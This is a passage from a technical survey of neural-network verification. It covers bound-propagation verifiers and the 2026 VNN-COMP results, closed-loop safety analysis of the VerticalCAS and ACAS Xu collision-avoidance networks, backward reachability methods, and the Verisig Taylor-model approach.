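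This avoids the wrapping effect in the example of the turning square. To find the largest x₁ after eight rotations of 45 degrees, we start with d = (1, 0). Eight transposed rotations bring d back to (1, 0), so the answer is the largest x₁ in the original square, which is 1, whereas the repeated boxes gave 16. Disturbances are also simple to include, because the support function of a Minkowski sum P ⊕ Q is the sum of the support functions of P and Q. Colas Le Guernic and Antoine Girard applied support functions to systems that switch between linear modes in 2009, and the reachability tool SpaceEx uses support functions too.

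In linear bound propagation, the direction is the vector of weights on a layer's outputs. Step 3 multiplies it by the transposed weight matrix, as in the linear system, and the final minimum is a support function of the input box. But at the ReLUs, the method scales each entry of the direction by the slope of a line and adds the line's intercept to a running constant. The result is therefore a bound on the margin rather than its exact minimum.

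A backward pass gives a bound in one direction, while a zonotope, once computed, gives one in any direction. The backward pass is still better suited to classifiers because they need few directions. Ten classes need nine, and a benchmark with 100 classes needs 99, which a computer can stack as the rows of one matrix.

### Splitting neurons instead of pixels

α,β-CROWN starts by looking for a counterexample. It takes many images in the box and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that most reduces the margin. If that fails, it tries a single round of linear bounds, and if the result is still inconclusive, it turns to branch and bound.

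One option is to cut the input box. Li and colleagues describe a rule that chooses the input i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is its coefficient in the linear bound and [lᵢ, uᵢ] is its range. This product measures how much the input contributes to the bound. The rule works well with a handful of inputs, but halving one pixel's range in an image changes only one of thousands of terms in the bound.

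The other option is to split an undecided ReLU into active and inactive cases, which removes the need to approximate it. A neuron often depends on many pixels, so fixing its state can improve the bound much more than splitting one pixel's range.

The bound also has to use the fact that the branch covers only part of the box. Consider again the lower bound on ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. In the branch with x ≥ 0, the output is x, but the minimum of x over the whole box is −1. That is worse than the bound of 0 available before the split. β-CROWN corrects this by subtracting a multiple of the split neuron's input. For any β ≥ 0, the term βx is never negative in this branch, so

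x ≥ x − βx.

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, which is the true minimum. With one input, a tool could shorten the interval to [0, 1]. But in a classifier, the neuron's input may combine thousands of pixels, so the condition cuts diagonally across the box and no smaller box can represent it. The extra term is still a weighted sum of neuron values, so the backward pass can include it. The verifier tunes every β together with the slopes α. Once it has fixed all the undecided ReLUs, the remaining problem is linear and the best β values give the exact answer, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

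Each branch repeats the same matrix multiplications on the same weights, with different ranges and fixed neurons, which is the kind of work graphics processors are built for. Li and colleagues say a backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training, and that one processor can handle tens of thousands of subproblems at once. By contrast, the simplex method, which Reluplex relies on, takes a long sequence of steps that depend on earlier ones.

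Later additions reduce the number of branches. Cutting planes are extra constraints that hold for the true network but exclude part of the relaxation. Clip-and-Verify, which Kaulen and colleagues list as new in 2025, removes the parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already settled and uses the rest to tighten the neurons' ranges.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP converts points into scores one benchmark at a time. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets 100, and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark of 12 instances counts as much as one of 1,080. A correct answer earns the same points however long it takes, provided it arrives within the time limit. The regular track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, for a maximum score of 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top six tools and for nnenum:

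| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes and stars | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | logic solving with network bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
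| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when CORA came fourth and NNV fifth among seven tools. The 2026 field had thirteen.

The penalty for wrong answers affected the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in a sentence classification benchmark, but penalties for 86 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had left those 86 instances unanswered, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

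NNV finished ahead of CORA because it scored on 19 benchmarks and CORA scored on 13. On the 12 benchmarks where both scored, CORA averaged 86 points and NNV averaged 77.

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors. PyRAT uses zonotopes, but it also splits neurons and runs on a graphics processor. Its third place suggests that the shape of the sets matters less than neuron splitting and graphics processors. NNV and nnenum run their star-set analyses on ordinary processors.

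### Where set-based tools keep up

The next table counts proofs on four image benchmarks, leaving out counterexamples. A dash means that the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 88 | 93 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 75 | 80 | – |
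| VGG16 | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 | – | – |

All four tools did almost equally well on MetaRoom even though it has more inputs than CIFAR-100, so a large number of inputs does not by itself make a classifier hard for set-based tools. MetaRoom's networks recognise objects in a room, and the input sets cover tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Each pixel's range is therefore very small, which probably leaves few ReLUs undecided.

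The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are deliberately hard, because their proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple, which optimises its slopes but never splits, proved no instances on either. The 127 proofs that α,β-CROWN found on CIFAR-100 and the 139 on TinyImageNet therefore came mostly from branch and bound. CORA entered both benchmarks but is missing from the results because it timed out on every instance.

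NNV's results on these two benchmarks look surprisingly good, but some may come from its statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees rather than strict proofs. n2v, a Python successor to NNV from the same group, proved nothing on either benchmark.

The gap almost disappears when a single pass is nearly enough. On a benchmark of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, α,β-CROWN proved 121 instances, SuperSimple 120, NNV 119 and CORA 116.

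Other benchmarks are difficult for every tool. Konstantin Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, allowing 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14 percent of those for one wide network. A competition benchmark used 60 instances from these networks, 36 of which had taken more than 100 seconds in Kaulen's test. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, PyRAT 16 and NNV three. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only −1 or 1, no tool proved that any property held, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances.

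The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its result here is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

### When curved enclosures help

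All these methods enclose an activation between straight lines. For a smooth activation such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, a polynomial can follow the curve more closely. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used polynomial zonotopes to test this on classifiers. They compared Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate near the centre of a neuron's range, with Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted to the whole range.

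The choice of enclosure makes no difference when the input set is small, because tanh is almost straight over a short interval, and the two enclosures matched to eight digits. If the set is very large, the property becomes false, so no enclosure can prove it. ReLU networks don't benefit either, because a ReLU has a corner instead of a smooth curve.

On single layers of 16 tanh neurons, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev enclosure when the neurons' inputs could vary by 0.5 in each direction, and 13 times as wide when the inputs could vary by 4. But over two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3.

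Xie and Alanwar also verified a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels and six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons. They used two factors, one that brightens or darkens the whole image and one that changes its contrast, because letting each pixel vary separately would require 784 shared factors in the polynomials. With interval arithmetic, they proved nothing for any of the 60 test digits. For changes in contrast of up to 30 percent, they proved the full range for 58 digits with the Chebyshev method and 52 with the Taylor method.

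These experiments compared polynomials with interval arithmetic and other polynomials, so they do not show that polynomials would beat α,β-CROWN on image classifiers. A separate test on softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, suggests that curved enclosures improve only a little on straight-line ones. For three classes, the decision stays the same as long as no score changes by more than 0.75. Interval arithmetic could prove this for changes up to 0.456, and a straight-line Chebyshev enclosure for changes up to 0.614. Degree 2 raised the limit to 0.654, but degree 4 reached only 0.622.

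Splitting the input box can also matter more than the choice of polynomial. On a tanh classifier with just two inputs, Xie and Alanwar tried to prove that the label stays constant in a small box around each point of the plane. The Taylor method failed on 24.7 percent of the plane and the Chebyshev method on 23.6 percent. Cutting each box in half once reduced the Taylor method's failure rate to 22.1 percent.

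## Collision-avoidance networks in the loop

Each ACAS Xu property in the earlier case concerns a single instant. In flight, the system issues a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes the state that the next network receives as input. Researchers test tools for this closed-loop problem on VerticalCAS, a smaller system related to ACAS Xu that issues advisories to climb or descend rather than turn.

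### Nine networks and a pilot

VerticalCAS models an encounter between the pilot's own aircraft, called the ownship, and an intruder in level flight. Sasaki and colleagues describe the state with four quantities:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, in feet
- ḣ₀, the ownship's climb rate in feet per second, which is negative in a descent
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation
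- the previous advisory

There are nine advisories: "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend" and six orders to climb or descend at at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. (The competition report gives these rates in feet per second, apparently an error, since 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound.) There is one network for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes h, ḣ₀ and τ as inputs, has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and returns nine scores. The system issues the advisory with the highest score, which determines which network is used in the next second.

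The pilot then has some freedom in how hard to accelerate. After "do not descend" or an ordinary order to climb, the upward acceleration a can be g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. A strengthened order to climb allows only g/3, and "clear of conflict" allows −g/8, 0 or g/8. If the advisory repeats and the aircraft already complies, a is 0. One second later, the new altitude difference and climb rate are

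h′ = h − ḣ₀ − a/2 and ḣ₀′ = ḣ₀ + a,

and τ has fallen by one.

A near mid-air collision is when two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The benchmark tests only the vertical condition, requiring h to be above 100 or below −100 at each of the first ten steps.

### Advice that comes too late

Verifying an open-loop property does not establish whether a system avoids collisions. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. The aircraft meet in a second or less, and in that time a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways, while the near-collision zone extends 500 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter the property covers ends in a near collision, whatever the network advises.

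A sequence of advisories can also be useless even when each one is reasonable on its own. A controller that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy property 3, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

Open-loop verification can also mislead in the opposite direction, by finding a property violation in a state that the closed loop never reaches. For example, if a controller always turns away at long range, a fault that appears only when the aircraft are facing each other 1,500 feet apart may do no harm. Deciding whether it matters requires a model of how the aircraft move.

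### Four rates of descent

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. Initially, τ is 25 and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict".

The full specification covers every choice the pilot could make. With three accelerations available each second, ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. The competition lets tools simplify this by using one preset acceleration at each step, either always the middle one or always the worst one, which brings the ownship closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach, a tool that combines linear bounds with Taylor models, ran both versions. JuliaReach, a Julia toolbox, ran only the middle one. The tools agreed on every verdict, and no query took more than 0.4 seconds.

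Sasaki and colleagues do not list the advisories, but the update equations reproduce all eight verdicts if the advisories call for upward acceleration from the first second. The table shows the resulting minimum vertical separation when the intruder starts 129 feet below.

| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration: separation | Verdict | Worst acceleration: separation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
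| −19.5 | 108.8 ft | verified | 106.1 ft | verified |
| −22.5 | 102.8 ft | verified | 97.7 ft | falsified |
| −25.5 | 94.8 ft | falsified | 88.7 ft | falsified |
| −28.5 | 85.8 ft | falsified | 79.4 ft | falsified |

The falsified verdicts in the last two rows are weak evidence about the networks. At −25.5, even the strongest allowed climb leaves a separation of 99.5 feet after two seconds, so no advisory could have met the specification, and the same is true at −28.5. The only value at which the result depends on how hard the pilot pulls up is −22.5. None of the violations is a near collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally.

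A verified result for the middle acceleration does not cover a pilot who responds more gently. Even the worst-case version may not cover every pilot, because it picks the most dangerous acceleration one second at a time, and a less dangerous choice at one step could lead to a state where the networks give worse advice later.

Switching between networks adds little difficulty here because CROWN-Reach proves at each step that every state in its set receives the same advisory, so it never has to follow two networks at once. CORA and JuliaReach still needed special-purpose code because neither supports this combination of discrete time and several controllers.

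### ACAS Xu from the collision backward

Closed-loop ACAS Xu is harder because the aircraft turn, their speeds vary and the possible encounters are far more diverse. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues propagated star sets through ten encounters, including a head-on approach and two tail chases. NNV proved all ten safe, but only from small starting sets in which the speeds and angles were fixed and only the ownship's position could vary. In one tail chase, they let only one coordinate vary, because varying both split the sets until memory ran out. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) later proposed more closed-loop ACAS Xu benchmarks, with code for a simple turning aircraft and an F-16. These are not among the 12 benchmarks of ARCH-COMP 2026.

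Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover the whole operating range. They assume that sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so any collision they find cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow pilot.

They first changed the controller by quantising the state, which means rounding the positions, heading and speeds to a grid before running the network. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, so a single run of the network settles the whole cell. The search starts from the collisions:

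1. Cover all near-collision states with small sets, and pair each set with every advisory that could have come just before it.
2. Undo one second of flight under that advisory. At a fixed turn rate, the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so the matrix e^(−A) carries the set back exactly.
3. List the grid cells that the earlier set touches. Run each of the five networks that could have been active there, and keep the cells where the output is the advisory assumed in step 2.
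4. If a kept cell puts the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, report a path to a collision. If no cells remain, drop the branch. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the states that remain.

The sets are exact for the quantised controller apart from a slight widening of the speeds at the start. Each path to a collision must still be tested on the original networks, without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, the search halves a grid size and runs again. Bak and Tran prove that the process ends with either a proof for the quantised controller or a collision in the original system. A proof for the quantised controller would cover an aircraft that rounded its inputs in the same way, but not the original networks.

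The first attempt used cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 starting cases. It usually found a collision in the original system within a minute. The table describes four collisions from the experiments.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. |
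| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | The ownship is already leaving the intruder's path, and the system turns it back. |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | The system keeps ordering right turns, and the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart. |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s | Late in the encounter, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advice switches from weak left to strong right. |

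The 61-second encounter is the most troubling, because the aircraft would have missed each other without the system. Developers often judge such systems by comparing collision counts with and without them over many simulations, but a good average can hide collisions that the system causes. The 75-second encounter is much more marginal, since it misses the 500-foot limit by only 1.5 feet.

Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the quantised controller safe in that range by checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the proof leaves out most practical speeds.

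Random simulation found far less than the backward search. At equal altitude, each batch of 1.5 million encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07, because the timing has to match. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, no collision occurred with the ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

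Bak and Tran also compared their method with a forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, a similar system with smaller networks. At fixed speeds, the forward analysis took 227 processor-hours. The backward search took 60.6 seconds of elapsed time on the larger ACAS Xu networks, or at most about two processor-hours. But the forward method can account for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, which the backward search leaves out.

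The collisions do not show that a deployed ACAS Xu system would fail, because the networks compress a table from an early prototype and a later version may behave differently. Bak and Tran did not test the original table, so the faults could come from the table or from the compression.

### Why a network cannot run in reverse

Bak and Tran ran the networks forward on every cell instead of working backward through them. This was practical because the grid has only five dimensions: two for relative position, one for heading and two for speed. Larger systems would have too many cells, so they need another way to find the preimage of a set, meaning all the states that lead into it.

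Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u and the network is u = −2 max(0, x), so the closed loop is x′ = −|x|. The states 1 and −1 both lead to −1, so the next state does not determine the previous one. A larger network discards much more information, because every ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero. The preimage of a simple set can consist of many separate pieces, some of which may be unbounded. A tool also cannot invert the plant and then the network, because inverting the plant requires u, which depends on the unknown x.

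Linear bounds can get around this. The tool picks a region that contains every state of interest, encloses the network between linear functions over that region, and finds the smallest and largest x that could lead into the target. In the example, if the region is [−2, 1] and the target is [−2, −1.5], the true preimage is also [−2, −1.5]. The triangle around the ReLU lets its output rise to (x + 2)/3, so the relaxed loop allows every x′ from (x − 4)/3 to −|x|. This range overlaps the target exactly when x ≤ −0.5, so the enclosure is [−2, −0.5], three times as wide as the true set.

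A smaller region gives tighter bounds. In 2023 Nicholas Rober and colleagues used known limits on the control input to shrink the region before bounding the network. Later that year Michael Everett and colleagues published DRIP, which needs no such limits. It uses each enclosure as the region for the next pass. In the example, the ReLU is inactive everywhere on [−2, −0.5], so a second pass returns exactly [−2, −1.5].

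Repeating the calculation does not always help. For example, if the target is [−1, −0.5], the preimage consists of two intervals, [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Any single interval containing both must include 0, even though a system at 0 stays there and never reaches the target.

### Exact sets with binary factors

A hybrid zonotope can represent both intervals without the gap. It is a zonotope with extra generators whose factors can only be −1 or 1. Linear equations may tie the factors together. The two intervals in the example are the set of all

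x = 0.75β + 0.25α, where β is either −1 or 1 and α lies anywhere between them.

The binary factor β determines the interval, and α determines the point within it. For a ReLU network, each undecided ReLU adds four ordinary factors, three equations and one binary factor, which indicates whether the ReLU is active.

The method propagates a region of states forward and stores every pair (x₁, xₜ) of a starting state and the state it leads to. To find a preimage without inverting the network, it keeps the pairs whose second entry lies in the target and takes their first entries. To find the forward reachable set, it restricts the first entry of the same pairs and takes the second entries.

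*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* applies reachability analysis to closed loops in which recurrent networks model both the plant and the controller. Each layer receives values from the layer below and from its own previous step. To preserve the dependency between these inputs, the method keeps the equations they share, so each pair of values comes from the same starting state. The method can therefore compute exact reachable sets without unrolling the network.

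Checking whether two of these sets overlap requires a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables may take only whole-number values. The number of combinations can double with each undecided ReLU, so the paper limits the number of binary factors. If a ReLU's input ranges over [l, u], its triangle has area −lu/2. The method represents the ReLUs with the largest triangles exactly and uses the triangle for the others. Raising the limit can only tighten the set, and the set becomes exact once the limit covers every undecided ReLU.

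The main example has two connected carts, with 12 recurrent units in total. Only nine ReLUs were undecided after five steps, so computing exact sets was practical. The method found all the starting states that led into a small unsafe region at step 5, along with the trajectories from those states to the region. The paper still recommends forward analysis for most safety proofs, because the starting set is usually much smaller than the region that backward analysis has to cover. Backward sets are most useful when a proof fails, since they identify the starting states responsible.

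### Meeting in the middle

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use backward analysis for proofs as well. Their method runs forward from the starting set and backward from the target, and compares the two results at a step in between.

With disturbances, the backward set for an unsafe target differs from the one for a goal. The first consists of all states that *may* reach the target under some disturbance. The computed set has to contain all of them, so an enclosure is sound. The backward set for a goal consists of the states that *must* reach it under every disturbance. An enclosure could include states that don't meet this condition, so this set has to be approximated from inside.

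FABRIC extends DRIP to nonlinear plants, enclosing the states that may reach an unsafe set. It bounds the equations of motion with polyhedra, describes these and the network with a mixed-integer program, and shrinks the region after each pass. Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with HyBReach-MILP, Rober and colleagues' 2023 tool, over five backward steps. On a unicycle car with a medium-sized controller, FABRIC took 125 seconds instead of 4,981 and produced a set with about one fortieth of the volume. On a six-state model of a rotating rigid body, its set was more than 2,900 times smaller. HyBReach-MILP often reached its time limit, which loosened its bounds, so these ratios depend partly on the limit. On TORA, a cart with a rotating weight, HyBReach-MILP was faster, but its set was about 3.5 times as large.

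For a goal, the most successful version samples points from the enclosure and keeps those that are certain to reach the goal. It fits a large box inside the convex hull of these points. It must then check the box with a forward analysis, because some points between good samples may miss the goal. An earlier tool, BURNS, found larger sets on TORA but no usable set on either of the harder systems.

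To prove that a system avoids an unsafe set, FABRIC checks that no forward set overlaps it and that the last forward set overlaps none of the backward sets. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside the backward set. The next table compares FABRIC's times for the largest controllers with those of forward analysis alone.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reach the goal | FABRIC, avoid the unsafe set |
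|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Rigid body | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

A single forward analysis can check both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. FABRIC's two runs together are 3.7 times as fast as the forward analysis on the unicycle, but they take about twice as long on the rigid body and nearly eight times as long on TORA. Replacing only three of the 50 forward steps with backward ones produced the speedup on the unicycle, though the experiments do not isolate the reason. Akinwande and colleagues chose each split by hand and kept at least three quarters of the steps forward, because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one.

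## Networks rewritten as dynamical systems: Verisig and neural ODEs

A closed-loop tool usually needs one method for the network and another for the plant. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) removes the need for a separate network method by rewriting the network as a set of differential equations. An existing reachability tool can then analyse the network and plant together without changes to its code. The method works for networks whose activation function is tanh or the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

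### A layer that runs for one unit of time

A hybrid system has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations for the continuous variables. When the variables meet a condition called a guard, the system can jump to another mode and reset some of the variables.

The sigmoid's derivative depends only on the sigmoid's own value, since σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). To turn this into motion, Ivanov and colleagues hold the neuron's input x fixed and multiply it by an artificial time t:

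g(t) = σ(tx).

By the chain rule,

dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = ½ and g(1) = σ(x).

The neuron's output is therefore the position at t = 1 of a point that starts at ½. For tanh, the equation is dg/dt = x(1 − g²) and the point starts at 0.

Each layer becomes a mode that lasts one unit of this time, during which the values of all its neurons change at once. At t = 1, a jump multiplies these values by the next weight matrix, adds the bias and stores the results as the next layer's inputs. It also resets the neuron values to ½ and the clock to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables (a value and an input for each neuron), plus one variable for the clock and one for the output. The plant's clock stops while the network runs.

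Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with inputs y₁ between 2 and 3 and y₂ between 1 and 2, and the network

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2).

The first neuron's input ranges over [0.9, 1.4] and the second's over [0.9, 1.5]. In one unit of time, the neurons' values move from ½ to the ranges [0.711, 0.802] and [0.711, 0.818]. The final jump computes u, which lies in [5.69, 6.49].

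The encoding is exact, so any looseness comes from the reachability tool. But the encoding does not make verification easier. Ivanov and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights. For deeper networks, their proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that the decidability result for linear dynamical systems over a finite horizon depends on the same conjecture.

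### How Flow* advances a set

Verisig passes the hybrid system to Flow*, a reachability tool that represents sets with Taylor models. In a Taylor model of a function f over a domain D, f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D, where p is the polynomial and I the interval. Adding two Taylor models means adding their polynomials and their intervals. The product has the polynomial p₁p₂ and the interval

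B(p₁)I₂ + B(p₂)I₁ + I₁I₂,

where B(p) is an interval that contains all values of p over D.

Flow* follows a differential equation by Picard iteration: it inserts a trial solution into the right-hand side, integrates, and takes the result as the next trial. For the first neuron above, with x in [0.9, 1.4], a step from t = 0 to t = 0.1 could go as follows:

1. Start with the constant g = ½. The right-hand side is x/4, and integrating it gives g = ½ + xt/4.
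2. Insert this and integrate again, which gives g = ½ + xt/4 − x³t³/48.
3. Keep ½ + xt/4 as the polynomial. The term left out is at most 0.14³/48, or about 0.000057.
4. Try [−0.0001, 0.0001] as the interval for the whole error. Inserting the polynomial with any error of that size and integrating gives an error below 0.00006. This fits inside the interval tried, which proves that the true solution does too.

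At t = 0.1 the result is g = ½ + 0.025x, to within 0.00006. The next step starts from this Taylor model, and ten such steps complete the layer. Because x remains in the polynomial, the analysis tracks how the neuron's output depends on its input and, through the input, on the plant's state.

### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Ivanov and colleagues first tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement-learning task in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1u² points at each step, where u is the thrust. Developers usually consider the task solved if the car averages at least 90 points over 100 test runs, but Verisig can check that it earns at least 90 from every starting position.

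The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Because it behaves very differently across the starting positions from −0.6 to −0.4, Ivanov and colleagues split that range into 13 intervals. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them, taking 8 to 24 minutes each and about three hours in total. It failed on the leftmost interval, where they found that a car starting at −0.6 scores only 88.

The second test used a six-variable quadrotor model that follows a planned path past obstacles for 30 steps. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons picks one of eight commands at each step. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan from all 16 parts of the starting set, taking 11 to 59 minutes for each part. The discrete commands made verification harder than in the Mountain Car test, because one set of states can lead to several commands and the tool has to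 follow every resulting path.

To compare Verisig with other solvers, Ivanov and colleagues left out the plant and computed the output ranges of networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. The alternative method enclosed each sigmoid between piecewise-linear functions with about 100 pieces and used Gurobi to solve the resulting mixed-integer program. Gurobi was faster on small or shallow networks, but its time grew exponentially with depth. Verisig's time grew linearly, because each extra layer only adds another mode of the same kind.

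### Removing the artificial time

The encoding wastes work because Flow* has to compute g at every moment from 0 to 1, although only the value at t = 1 matters. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, dropped the integration and built a Taylor model of each sigmoid directly. Their method bounds the neuron's input, expands the sigmoid around the midpoint of that range and bounds the error with Taylor's theorem. For the neuron with x in [0.9, 1.4], the second-order result is

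σ(x) = 0.7595 + 0.1827d − 0.0474d² ± 0.0002, where d = x − 1.15.

This single formula replaces the ten time steps. On a cruise-control benchmark whose network has three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the time for each of 20 starting sets fell from more than nine hours to about 25 minutes. In another benchmark, a small racing car steers round a corner using 21 laser distance readings. Some of its starting sets had taken more than a day, and the new version finished each in less than an hour. The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor, because its plant accounts for more of the computation.

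Ivanov and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gurobi on the cruise-control network, whose inputs include the gap between the cars and their relative speed. The mixed-integer method takes each input as a separate interval, so it loses the dependencies between them. It needed more than an hour in most cases, and its error was about ten times that of the Taylor models.

However, direct expansion fails on wide ranges. The sigmoid, extended to complex numbers, becomes infinite at ±πi. Xie and Alanwar show that its Taylor series around a midpoint m is therefore useful only within a distance of √(m² + π²) from m, which is π for a range centred on 0. Beyond that distance, extra terms make the enclosure worse, so a tool has to split the range or use a different kind of polynomial.

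### Verisig 2.0

The interval part of a Taylor model can also grow from layer to layer, because each multiplication widens it in proportion to B(p). If the set is tilted, enclosing it in a box with these ranges causes the wrapping effect inside the network. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues countered this in *Verisig 2.0* with two techniques that other researchers had developed for differential equations.

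Preconditioning factors the linear part of the Taylor models into a rotation Q and a triangular matrix R. The tool computes the sigmoids' Taylor models from Q, without the accumulated intervals, and then substitutes the remaining terms. Shrink wrapping starts once the interval makes up more than 1 percent of the set's range. It replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one with no interval part, here a box with a new variable for each side. The accumulated error is then part of the polynomial, so later steps can rotate and stretch it without enclosing it in another box.

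The table gives times in seconds for some of the benchmarks. B5 is a test system with three state variables.

| Task | Hidden layers × neurons | Earlier Verisig | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B5, sigmoid | 3 × 100 | 1,063 | 196 | 51 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 3 × 20 | 136 | 83 | 50 |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | 33 | 52 | 48 |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 | unknown | 4,311 | 1,241 |
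| Cruise control | 3 × 20 | unknown | 1,512 | 529 |
| Racing car | 2 × 64 | 52,021 | 3,654 | 3,411 |

The earlier version in this comparison already used direct Taylor models, so the gains come from the two new techniques, the new implementation, and parallel processing. Ivanov and colleagues report a speedup of up to 21 times, which is the B5 result with Verisig 2.0 using 40 cores and the earlier version using one. With one core each, Verisig 2.0 was about five times as fast on B5 and 14 times as fast on the racing car. The gain in precision is clearer, as Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of the 17 combinations of task and network and the earlier version verified 11.

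ReachNN*, a tool that fits polynomials to samples of the network's output, proved 9 of the 13 combinations it could handle. It took 31 seconds on B5 with sigmoids, which was faster than Verisig 2.0, but 3.7 hours on TORA. Sampling works best with few inputs, because the number of samples needed rises quickly as the number of inputs grows.

None of the four tools at ARCH-COMP in 2026 uses the original encoding. Direct enclosures avoid the integration and also work for ReLUs, which have a corner and so can't be described by a smooth differential equation as the sigmoid can. Some tools analyse the network separately and convert the result into a Taylor model, as *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) does with zonotopes. Others pass Taylor models through both the plant and the network, which preserves the relations between them. *POLAR-Express* (2023) took this approach and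 reported the fastest and tightest results in a comparison with six other tools.

### Networks that already are differential equations

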